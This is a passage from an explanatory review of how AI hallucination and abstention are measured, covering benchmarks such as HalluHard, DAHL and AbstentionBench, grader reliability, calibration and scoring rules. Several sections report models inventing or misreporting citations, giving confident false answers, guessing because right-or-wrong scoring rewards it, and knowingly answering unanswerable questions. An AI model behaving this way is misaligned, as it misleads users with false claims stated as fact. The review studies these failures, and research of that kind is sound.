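*ROUNDS* provides better evidence. In its main free-text prompt, Fang and colleagues asked the models for a single disease and didn't mention abstaining. In a second run, they let the models reply "abstain" if the information was too limited to settle on a diagnosis. Med42-70B abstained in 0.2% of cases and MedGemma 27B in 11.9%, and the average across the seven models was about 5%.

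Average accuracy in this free-text run was about 55%, so roughly 40% of the replies were diagnoses that didn't match the answer key. In multiple choice, the models chose a wrong option in 23% of cases. All seven models gave more wrong diagnoses in free text, even though they could abstain there. For these models and cases, multiple choice underestimated how often the models gave false answers in free text.

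The instructions also told the models not to abstain just because a case was difficult, so a prompt that let them abstain more freely might have reduced the number of wrong answers. That number includes diagnoses that didn't match the reference but that a doctor might consider reasonable. However, GPT-5-mini seems to have marked too many answers correct, which would make the true number of wrong diagnoses higher.

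A wrong diagnosis stated as fact is a hallucination in the broad sense, but the model may have misread the symptoms rather than invented an answer. Wrong answers about the news can come from real sources. For example, one question in Hindi was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10–12%, and models based their answers on those.

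Suzgun and colleagues attribute 71.5% of the errors in their multiple-choice test to finding the wrong source or no useful source. They didn't publish the same breakdown for free text, but options could help to catch some of these errors. If a model finds a figure of 10–12% and the options include 7% but nothing near 10–12%, the mismatch is a sign that the figure may be wrong. If removing the options led the model to give that wrong figure, the answer would be false but not fabricated, because the figure came from a source.

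### Whether rankings survive

Suzgun and colleagues argue that multiple choice gives an upper bound on accuracy and still ranks models correctly. The first claim is well supported, since average accuracy was lower without options in all three paired studies. But the bound can be far too high to serve as an estimate. It also applies only to overall scores, because models occasionally answer a question correctly in free text but choose the wrong option, as *LongAudioSpan* found.

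In the news study, the six chatbots ranked in the same order in free text as in multiple choice under all three graders. But their scores on the main multiple-choice test varied widely, from 69.0% to 95.6%, and a ranking is more likely to stay the same when scores are far apart. Gemini 3 Pro was also tested on fewer of the paired questions, 100 in four languages, compared with 150 in six languages for each of the others.

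The model ranking in *From Small to Large* was less stable. The top four models ranked the same with and without options, and the rank correlation between formats was about 0.91 across all twelve. Lower in the ranking, MedGemma 27B led GPT-OSS 20B by 8.7 points with options and trailed it by 1.4 points without them.

The same two models also changed places in *ROUNDS*, but in the opposite direction. GPT-OSS 20B led by about 87% to 79% with the options, and MedGemma 27B led by about 65% to 58% without them. So we can't conclude that multiple choice always favours one of them. The result also depends on the questions, the instructions and how much each model can reason before answering.

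Rankings can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. MediPhi, a small medical model, came 14th of 21 on the original Polish exam questions but third on the reworked ones. In Polish, it had a strong bias towards the option "None of the answers is correct". On the exam for medical graduates, its score rose from 33% to 61% when Lasik and colleagues made that the right answer. On the English version of the exam, the same change lowered its score from 63% to 20%.

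The reversal was larger in the electrocardiography study. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came fifth of seven models in multiple choice, but first when a grader model marked its free-text answers and joint first when a human expert did. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on electrocardiography literature came first in multiple choice. Ahrens and colleagues used different questions for each method, so format isn't the only possible cause. The multiple-choice questions came from the same body of literature as the extra training, while the expert wrote new and often more complex questions.

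Even a multiple-choice ranking may depend on the layout of the options. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 layouts that differed only in details such as capital or lowercase letters, brackets or full stops, and line breaks or commas. They also controlled for option order. On one test, LLaVA-OV moved from second-lowest to first between two layouts, and its accuracy changed by nearly 50 points. They report only a weak correlation between multiple-choice rankings and open-ended results.

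A ranking is somewhat less likely to change when the gap between models is wide. On one of the image tests, GPT-5.2-mini averaged about 10 points more than GPT-5.2-nano and beat it in all 48 layouts. A larger Qwen model averaged only 3 points more than a smaller one and lost to it in 7 layouts. But no clear margin guarantees that a ranking will hold, since MedGemma 27B lost a lead of nearly 9 points when the options were removed.

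## Checking the claims in longer texts

When people ask a language model for an explanation or advice, it usually writes several paragraphs containing many factual statements. Claim checking, which tests those statements one at a time, usually goes like this:

1. A model answers an open question.
2. A second model extracts the single claims. Researchers call these *atomic claims*, because each contains one piece of information.
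3. A program searches the web or a fixed set of documents for evidence about each claim.
4. A grader model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
5. The testers divide the number of claims that failed by the number they checked.

The testers don't have to write a reference answer, so they can ask questions with many good answers, such as which material to use for a pump. But the result depends on how the second model divides the text and how much support the grader requires.

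### FActScore, SAFE and DAHL

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) helped make the single claim the standard unit for checking longer texts. It splits an answer into claims and measures factual precision, the share of those claims that are accurate. Without this splitting, a grader may mark a partly true sentence as wholly false.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024. For each claim, a model writes a Google query, reads the short extracts it returns, and uses them to write the next query. After five rounds, the model decides whether the results support the claim. According to Fan and colleagues, most later studies still use SAFE. Its companion question set, LongFact, has become too easy, partly because it covers topics that many websites describe. GPT-5 models hallucinate only about 1% of the claims in their answers to LongFact, even without searching the web.

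Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024) applied the FActScore approach to biomedicine in *DAHL*. They had GPT-4 write exam-style questions from 2,519 research papers and kept 8,573 that a reader could answer without seeing the paper. GPT-4o split each model's answers into claims, and a search service built on Llama 3 8B judged whether each claim was true. The DAHL score is the share of true claims in an answer, averaged over all answers. Scores ranged from 74% for MPT-7B to 94% for GPT-4o.

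The score leaves out replies such as "I don't know", so declining to answer doesn't lower a model's score. The score also doesn't show how often the model declined.

### How HalluHard works

By 2025, web search had made short questions easy too. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the highest score possible given the test's flawed questions. Fan and colleagues released HalluHard in February 2026 as a test meant to stay hard for models with search.

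It has 950 opening questions, which experts reviewed:

- **Law (250).** Most come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and 50 are new questions modelled on past California bar exams. One asks whether a court can admit testimony that the defendant had spoken of plans to visit his mother 1,000 miles away.
- **Research (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of scientific papers. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30.
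- **Medical guidelines (250).** GPT-5-mini wrote these from published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
- **Code (200).** These ask for help in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

After the model answers, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

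For law, research and medicine, the extractor picks out claims that include both a source and a statement of what it contains. It skips expressions of doubt and uncited false statements. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per field and checked up to five random claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and field.

The grader then searches in up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it can open web pages and PDFs and read the relevant passages. It makes two separate decisions:

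- **Does the reference exist?** The source must be real, and the details the model gave must match it.
- **Does the source support the claim?** Partial support counts as failure.

One model claimed that SimpleQA's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper is real, but SimpleQA excludes questions whose answers change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

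A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / extracted claims that the grader could verify

For code, the grader checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist, and for functions used with invented settings. One such error fails the answer, so the code rate is a share of answers rather than claims.

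### Results with and without web search

The table shows hallucination rates for eight of the 17 set-ups that Fan and colleagues tested. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Medicine | Research | Law | Code (per answer) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 91.1% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.7% | 79.4% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
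| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 thinking | 88.1% | 88.6% | 55.7% | 74.6% | 76.8% |

Search helped most in research and medicine, where it cut the hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 by more than half. But with search, GPT-5.2 thinking did slightly worse in law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse in code. The newest models in the study came out in December 2025, so the table is a poor guide to how often current models hallucinate.

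A true claim can also fail in HalluHard if the model cited the wrong source for it or added a detail that the source lacks, so an 84% hallucination rate doesn't mean that 84% of the claims were false. HalluHard required a particular source to fully support each claim, while DAHL required only that the claim be true. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their results, in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got only 6% of its claims wrong in DAHL and the newer GPT-5.2 failed on 73% of medical claims in HalluHard.

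Without search, the instruction to cite also puts pressure on the model, much as a letter-only test does. The model has to produce a reference from memory, leave the claim out or state that it can't give a reference. The instructions for law call for precise citations and don't mention declining. The model might therefore invent fewer references in ordinary conversation, where few users ask for a source after every sentence.

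### Invented sources and misreported ones

Fan and colleagues published separate failure rates for references and content on the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real source but misreport it:

| Model | Reference fails | Real source doesn't support the claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
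| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references for both models. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a real source barely changed, partly because more of its claims cited real sources when it could search. Among its claims with a valid reference, the share without full support fell from about 66% to 49%.

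A citation to a real paper that doesn't contain the stated result is harder for a reader to catch than a citation to a paper that doesn't exist, because the reader has to read the paper rather than just search for its title.

Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links in their search results. A model could therefore find the right paper and still have to guess at its details. Claude cited more encyclopaedias and GPT cited more research papers, so part of Claude's lead may come from choosing sources it could read.

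Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose in later answers in law, research and medicine, but fell in code, where conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to one function or one bug.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A low error rate per claim can still leave many answers with a mistake in them. If each claim has a probability e of being wrong, and errors are independent of each other, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

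1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 5% error rate and 12 claims, this is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Longer answers fare worse:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one error, at 5% per claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 30 | 79% |

Errors in real answers aren't independent. If a model misidentifies a disease, most of what it then writes about treatment may be wrong as well. When errors cluster like this, fewer answers contain one. If 5% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 12 claims, the share of answers containing an error can be as low as 5%, if those answers are wrong throughout, or as high as 60%, if no answer contains more than one error. Testers have to count the affected answers to find the actual share.

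The HalluHard table mixes rates per claim with rates per answer. Opus 4.5 with search has almost the same rate in medicine (29.2% of claims) as in code (29.0% of answers), but the two aren't directly comparable. If its medical answers had five claims each and errors were independent, about 82% of those answers would contain at least one hallucination. The averages in the last column combine three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate, so they are useful for ranking models but don't give the share of claims or answers that contain hallucinations.

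Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, counted how many answers contained hallucinations. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passages from medical textbooks and had it write a question and answer from each one. Medically trained annotators checked the answers against the passages and found hallucinations in 1,090 of 5,543, or 19.7%.

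The model was given the evidence, so this test measures how faithfully it used a supplied text rather than what it remembered. The definition of hallucination was also very wide, covering irrelevant answers and failures to follow instructions, so some of the 19.7% may contain no false statement.

The researchers also report that 98.8% of the items received the top score for plausibility, and they warn that a non-expert would struggle to spot the errors. They may be right, but the score is weak evidence for this because the annotators rated how relevant each item was to general practice, and an obviously wrong answer can be about a relevant subject.

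### Whether clinicians prefer answers with fewer errors

In a second experiment, clinicians ranked answers from eight models from best to worst and labelled each one good, okay or bad. Models that hallucinated less tended to get better labels, with a rank correlation of −0.71. With only eight models, a correlation at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if there were no real relationship.

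Pairs of clinicians agreed fairly well on the labels but hardly at all on the rankings. Their rank agreement averaged between 0.06 and 0.18 depending on the type of question, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. So clinicians seem to value accuracy but also want other things from an answer, and they seem to differ on what those are.

Asking for an exception, such as which tuberculosis drug is *not* safe for a patient with HIV, also raised hallucination rates by several percentage points. The link between hallucination and poor labels was slightly stronger on these questions, at −0.78.

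### Padding and omissions

In the earlier coke example, a few true remarks about blast furnaces lowered the rate per claim. Padding of this kind can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose a doctor asks when not to prescribe metformin, a diabetes drug, and the relevant guideline lists six situations. Three models answer:

| Answer | Claims | False claims | Error rate per claim | Situations covered |
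|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 2 | 20% | 5 of 6 |
| Padded | 30 | 3 | 10% | 5 of 6 |
| Vague | 4 | 0 | 0% | 1 of 6 |

The padded answer adds 20 statements about diabetes, one of them false. Its error rate is half that of the direct answer, although it contains more false statements and no more of the information the doctor needed. The vague answer has a perfect score but could be the most dangerous, because it omits five situations in which the drug might harm a patient.

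The HalluHard results include a mild case of this. Fan and colleagues ran Opus 4.5 on the law questions at different levels of reasoning effort. Its hallucination rate fell slightly, from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high effort. But its answers became more detailed, and the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 to 1,454. Multiplying the rates by these totals gives about 547 hallucinated claims at low effort and 651 at high effort. The true increase was probably larger, because the sample included at most five claims per answer.

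Answer length may also change how models compare in DAHL. GPT-4o had an error rate of about 6%, compared with 10% for Qwen2-72B, but GPT-4o's answers were more than twice as long. If both models made the same number of claims per character, GPT-4o would have made about 38% more false claims per answer. Whether that makes it worse depends on whether the reader needed the extra material.

To detect omissions, testers need two scores:

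precision = supported claims / claims made

recall = required facts stated / required facts

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise its precision by saying less, but argue that checking a fixed number of claims from each answer reduces the problem. This stops long answers from dominating the overall rate, but it can't detect omissions or correct for padding, because a random sample of a padded answer has the same expected error rate as the whole answer.

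To measure recall, evaluators must decide beforehand what a good answer should contain, so they again need the reference answer that claim checking was meant to avoid. This is practical when an authoritative list exists. For example, Colelough and colleagues asked their eight models to list all the contraindications to metformin, and six left out real ones or added unsupported ones. But an open question, such as how to redesign a pump, has no agreed list of required facts.

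### How often the grader is right

Fan and colleagues tested their grader against the judgements of two postgraduate students, who had checked about 120 claims from ten answers by hand. The researchers also ran SAFE and an OpenAI model with web search on the same claims.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE with the students' consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |
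| OpenAI model with search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard grader with the consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

Checking that a source exists is easier than checking content, and all three automatic methods did it about as well as a person. On content, the HalluHard grader came closest to the students. It led SAFE by only about seven claims out of 120, so a different set of ten answers could have produced a noticeably different gap.

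Even 87.9% agreement between the grader and people leaves a lot of room for error in the measured hallucination rate. The grader marked 29.6% of research claims from Opus 4.5 with search as hallucinated. If every disagreement went the same way, people would have put the rate as low as 18% or as high as 42%. Fan and colleagues found mistakes in both directions, which partly cancel out, so the true rate is probably much closer to 30%. It could still be several points off, so small differences between models on the benchmark mean little.

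In law, one person reviewed 100 of the grader's decisions and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. These rates may be slightly high, because a reviewer who has already seen the grader's verdict may be more inclined to accept it.

The automatic scoring in DAHL was less reliable. Seo and colleagues had two people score 99 answers and found a correlation of 0.55 between the human and automatic scores. The automatic scores therefore account for only about 30% of the variation in the human ones. They may be adequate for comparing averages over thousands of answers, but they don't reliably show whether a single answer is accurate.

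### What goes wrong in technical fields

SAFE's main weakness is that it uses search extracts instead of full documents. In one test, a model cited a review article on leptoquarks, a kind of hypothetical particle, for a claim about how they affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts described the article only in general terms. The HalluHard grader opened the article and found the supporting passage. Extracts that lacked the relevant text explained about half of the cases in which the HalluHard grader was right about content and SAFE was wrong.

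This problem especially affects technical facts because so many of them appear in tables, figures and footnotes. The heating value of coke, for example, is one row in a federal table of fuels, and a search extract might show the table's title without that row. A grader that treats missing evidence as failure would then count the correct value, 24.8, as a hallucination. An ambiguous phrase in an extract can also seem to confirm a false claim.

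A grader that reads full documents can still reject references to real sources. The HalluHard grader found a US appeals court decision that a model had cited, but rejected the reference because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. A person confirmed that the citation was correct. The grader also rejected a physics education paper because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. HalluHard's rules count that error as a hallucination, just as they would an invented paper.

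Much of the disagreement about content came from how literally to read a source. In one answer, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on helping physics students who get stuck, and added sample questions that a teacher might ask. The grader rejected the claim because the questions aren't in the book, while the two students checking the claim accepted them as illustrations of the book's ideas. On a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", the grader was too lenient and accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated. The two students also disagreed with each other about how literally to read a source, so a better search tool wouldn't settle such disagreements.

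Splitting a text into claims can cause errors, because a claim can lose the conditions that made it true. For example, shortening "don't give metformin to patients with severe kidney disease" to "don't give metformin" makes sound advice wrong. Seo and colleagues found that their checker often returned "false" or "unknown" when a claim depended on an earlier sentence, as in "This patient is not aware of the procedure". People used the surrounding text to interpret such claims. One "unknown" removed the whole answer from the DAHL score, so answers with many linked statements were more likely to be excluded.

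The number of claims also depends on who splits the text. Human annotators divided "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" into two claims, while GPT-4o kept it as one. If the patient were unconscious but could still move, one of two claims would be false under the human split, and one of one under GPT-4o's.

Code is even easier to take out of context. An answer may define a function in one line and use it in the next, and a grader given only the second line will search for the function online and report that it doesn't exist. This is why Fan and colleagues graded code by the whole answer.

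Expert checking avoids many of these mistakes but is too slow to use at scale. The annotators in the textbook study took about two minutes per judgement, which came to $0.68 per item at $20 an hour. The clinicians' comparison of eight models cost another $2.65 per item. Generating an item with the 70-billion-parameter model cost about $0.28.

The students took longer to check the HalluHard claims, at roughly five minutes each. At that speed, checking up to 1,500 claims in each of three fields for all 17 set-ups would take one person about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. The automatic grader took about as long as the OpenAI model with search and cost about a third as much. This is why large studies rely on graders like it and use people only to check a small sample.

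## What each format shows about knowing one's limits

A model that makes mistakes is much less dangerous if the user can tell which answers to doubt. The sign of a doubtful answer may be a number, such as the probability the model gives to option B, or a decision, such as replying "I don't know". A model can assign low confidence to an answer and still give it, so a test of one sign doesn't tell us much about the other.

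### Confidence in a printed option

Multiple choice makes confidence easy to measure, because the tester can read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter or ask it to state a percentage along with its choice. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 MedMCQA questions. It sorted each model's answers into ten bands by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the *expected calibration error*. It was 0.04 for GPT-5. For Mistral-7B it was 0.49, because the model got half the questions right while stating an average confidence of 99%.

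The researchers also added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. The models' confidence hardly fell, and the researchers conclude that the models failed to account for the uncertainty. This conclusion is doubtful because the warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model should have kept its confidence too.

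Calibration can also change while a model's knowledge stays the same. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four families of small open models before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour replies that raters like. On 500 multiple-choice questions, the gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy grew by 9 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling each model's probabilities with a single number removed nearly all of the calibration difference. The probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but they had become too extreme.

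### Removing the right answer

Good calibration on ordinary questions doesn't show that a model would notice if every option were wrong. To test this, Eltahir and colleagues deleted correct answers from pooled lists, and two other studies deleted them one question at a time.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on two new versions of MMLU questions. "None of the above" replaced the correct answer in one version and a wrong option in the other. Accuracy changed little when it replaced a wrong option, but typically fell by 30% to 50% when it replaced the correct answer. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In GPT-4o mini, the probability of the chosen option dropped by only about 0.03 on average when the correct answer was missing, so its confidence was a poor indicator that none of the other options was right.

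The drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. A model can calculate a mathematical result and find that it isn't among the options, but in ethics it has to compare the options with each other, and the best one left may be close enough to be chosen.

When the correct answer is removed from a multiple-choice question, one of the remaining options is sometimes good enough. For example, one question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is a fetus, but without that option "an embryo" is a reasonable choice. Tam and colleagues tried to exclude such questions, but a version of GPT-4o did most of the sorting, and its decisions matched people's on only 72.4% of a 200-question sample. Models may therefore have lost some marks for choosing a defensible option.

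People find these questions hard too. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was the right answer. They also point to eyewitnesses, who tend to pick someone from a line-up even when the culprit isn't there. A low score on such questions may therefore come more from a habit of picking an answer than from an inability to see that none fits.

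The wording of the extra option also matters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly chose this option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 13% when it was worded "Answer not found".

Training can make a model choose the "none" option more often, whether or not it is right. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions with this option. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none" was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none" was a distractor. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model improved overall. But if the test had used only questions where "none" was correct, the whole 29-point rise would have looked like better judgement, when part of it came from the model choosing "none" more often.

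### "Insufficient information" in medical questions

Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in their 500 medical questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The table compares four of the models before and after this change. A confident false answer means the model chose one of the remaining medical options and stated a confidence above 80%.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, answer removed | Confident false answers |
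|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5 ranks worst of the four models by how often it chose "insufficient information", but it gave by far the fewest confident false answers. It usually picked a wrong option but stated lower confidence in it. A doctor would see that doubt only if shown the percentage along with the chosen letter, and might then check the answer.

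The two kinds of confidence also differed for Mistral-7B. Its stated confidence averaged 99.8%, but the option it chose had an average probability of 66%. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, yet it gave a false answer to 62% of the questions. Agreement between the two figures therefore doesn't make either one a reliable warning of false answers.

This study is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it appears, because the researchers removed the correct option but left the clinical facts in place. Suppose the coke question offered only the values for anthracite, bituminous coal and coking coal, plus "insufficient information". For a model that recalled the correct value, 24.80, the accurate answer would be "none of the above" rather than "insufficient information", because the question would contain enough information and the list would be wrong.

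There was also no version with both the correct answer and the "insufficient information" option, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o chose that option more often than GPT-5 because it detected more missing answers or because it was more likely to choose it even when the answer was present.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A short-answer test doesn't list "I don't know" as an option, so a model can abstain only by producing that answer itself. Whether it does depends partly on what its training has rewarded. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing.

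Under ordinary scoring, a guess can earn a point and an abstention can't, so guessing raises a model's expected score even when the question is someone's birthday and the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for "I don't know", but its rubric could still score that reply below an answer with errors.

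The effect shows in two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues set side by side:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives nearly three times as many false answers.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. The tester chooses a confidence threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

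p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering raises the expected score when this value is above zero. Multiplying the inequality by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model therefore gets the highest expected score by answering only when its chance of being right is greater than the threshold.

| Threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Whenever there is any chance of being right |
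| 0.5 | 1 | Above 50% confidence |
| 0.75 | 3 | Above 75% confidence |
| 0.9 | 9 | Above 90% confidence |

(Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but that is a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

If each wrong answer loses one point, as in the AA-Omniscience index, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26 = −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores 24 − 75 = −51. gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstains more often, now scores much higher, but both models score below one that abstains on every question and gets 0.

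Some exams for people already work like this, including India's JEE engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold, because the right balance between errors and abstentions depends on the use, and a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. They also recommend building the penalty into the main benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few separate hallucination tests won't change what developers aim for.

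The mathematics shows how a model should behave to maximise its score, but not whether right-or-wrong benchmarks made today's models guess. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The remedy also requires models to apply the threshold stated in the prompt. Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, from four families at three stages of training, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Moon used an equivalent rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than t.

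Moon gave the models 500 short factual questions with different thresholds. In half of the conditions, the prompt also told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often they abstained on average.

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

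The extra line greatly increased abstention, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 did not. Without the line, models abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold. On average, models declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. Rewording the rule changed abstention more than changing the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, two paraphrases produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

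A high abstention rate can come from the instructions alone. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the models answered only 7% of the questions. When Moon told them never to abstain, they got between 35% and 61% right, so they had been declining many questions they could have answered correctly.

The models had some usable information about whether their answers were correct. Moon asked each one, in a new chat, whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a realistic probability. An outside program then gave the answer only when this probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With a penalty of 1, this scores about 18 points per 100 questions, compared with about 5 when the models decided for themselves using the "I abstain" line.

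This method needs suitable questions for the conversion. When Moon set it up on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than always abstaining.

To find out whether the models merely misjudged their chances, Moon showed them their own answers and told them the probability that each was correct. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.04. They scored 0.18 when the prompt left out the question and gave only the numbers. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded more clearly to the stated probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on real questions by only about 3 points.

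Other models do respond to thresholds, but imperfectly. Moon reports that in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, four leading commercial models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored below a model that always abstains. In another test Moon describes, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 68%, even when the prompt set no threshold. When the prompt did set one, it affected the model's decisions, but less than the model's own confidence did. The model abstained too often when its confidence was very low and answered too often when it was above 50%.

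Training a model on thresholds can also give fragile results. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to answer or abstain at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which wasn't used in training, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% at the stricter 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 0.75, where both versions had abstained on almost every question, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made them answer more than 90%.

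These results show that changing the scoring instructions isn't enough for small models, but they don't refute Kalai and colleagues. Their proposal is about what developers would train for over many models if the main benchmarks changed, and nobody has tested that yet.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is flawed. For example, someone might ask how much prednisone to give their dog when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. No amount of medical knowledge would let the model answer without the dog's weight.

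Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They cover six situations: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Most of the datasets also contain answerable questions, so the researchers could measure two things:

- **Recall** is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
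- **Precision** is the share of the model's abstentions that are on unanswerable questions.

The 20 models, none newer than early 2025, generally had high precision, so when they abstained, they usually had good reason to. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better than smaller ones.

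Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that training models to reason lowered recall by 24% on average. Recall fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps. The researchers had deleted all but the final sentence of some questions in these subjects, and the reasoning models often made up the missing facts and solved the resulting problem. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

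This fits the argument about incentives, because reasoning training usually rewards a correct final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu models saved at successive stages of training. Recall fell after the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but the stages also used different training questions, so the reward may not be the only cause.

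A model may notice a problem with a question and still answer it. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning before giving a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concluded that reasoning models can recognise that a problem has no solution but fail to say so in their answers. Instructions can bring out some of this ability. When Kirichenko and colleagues listed situations in which the model shouldn't answer, recall rose without a significant loss of precision.

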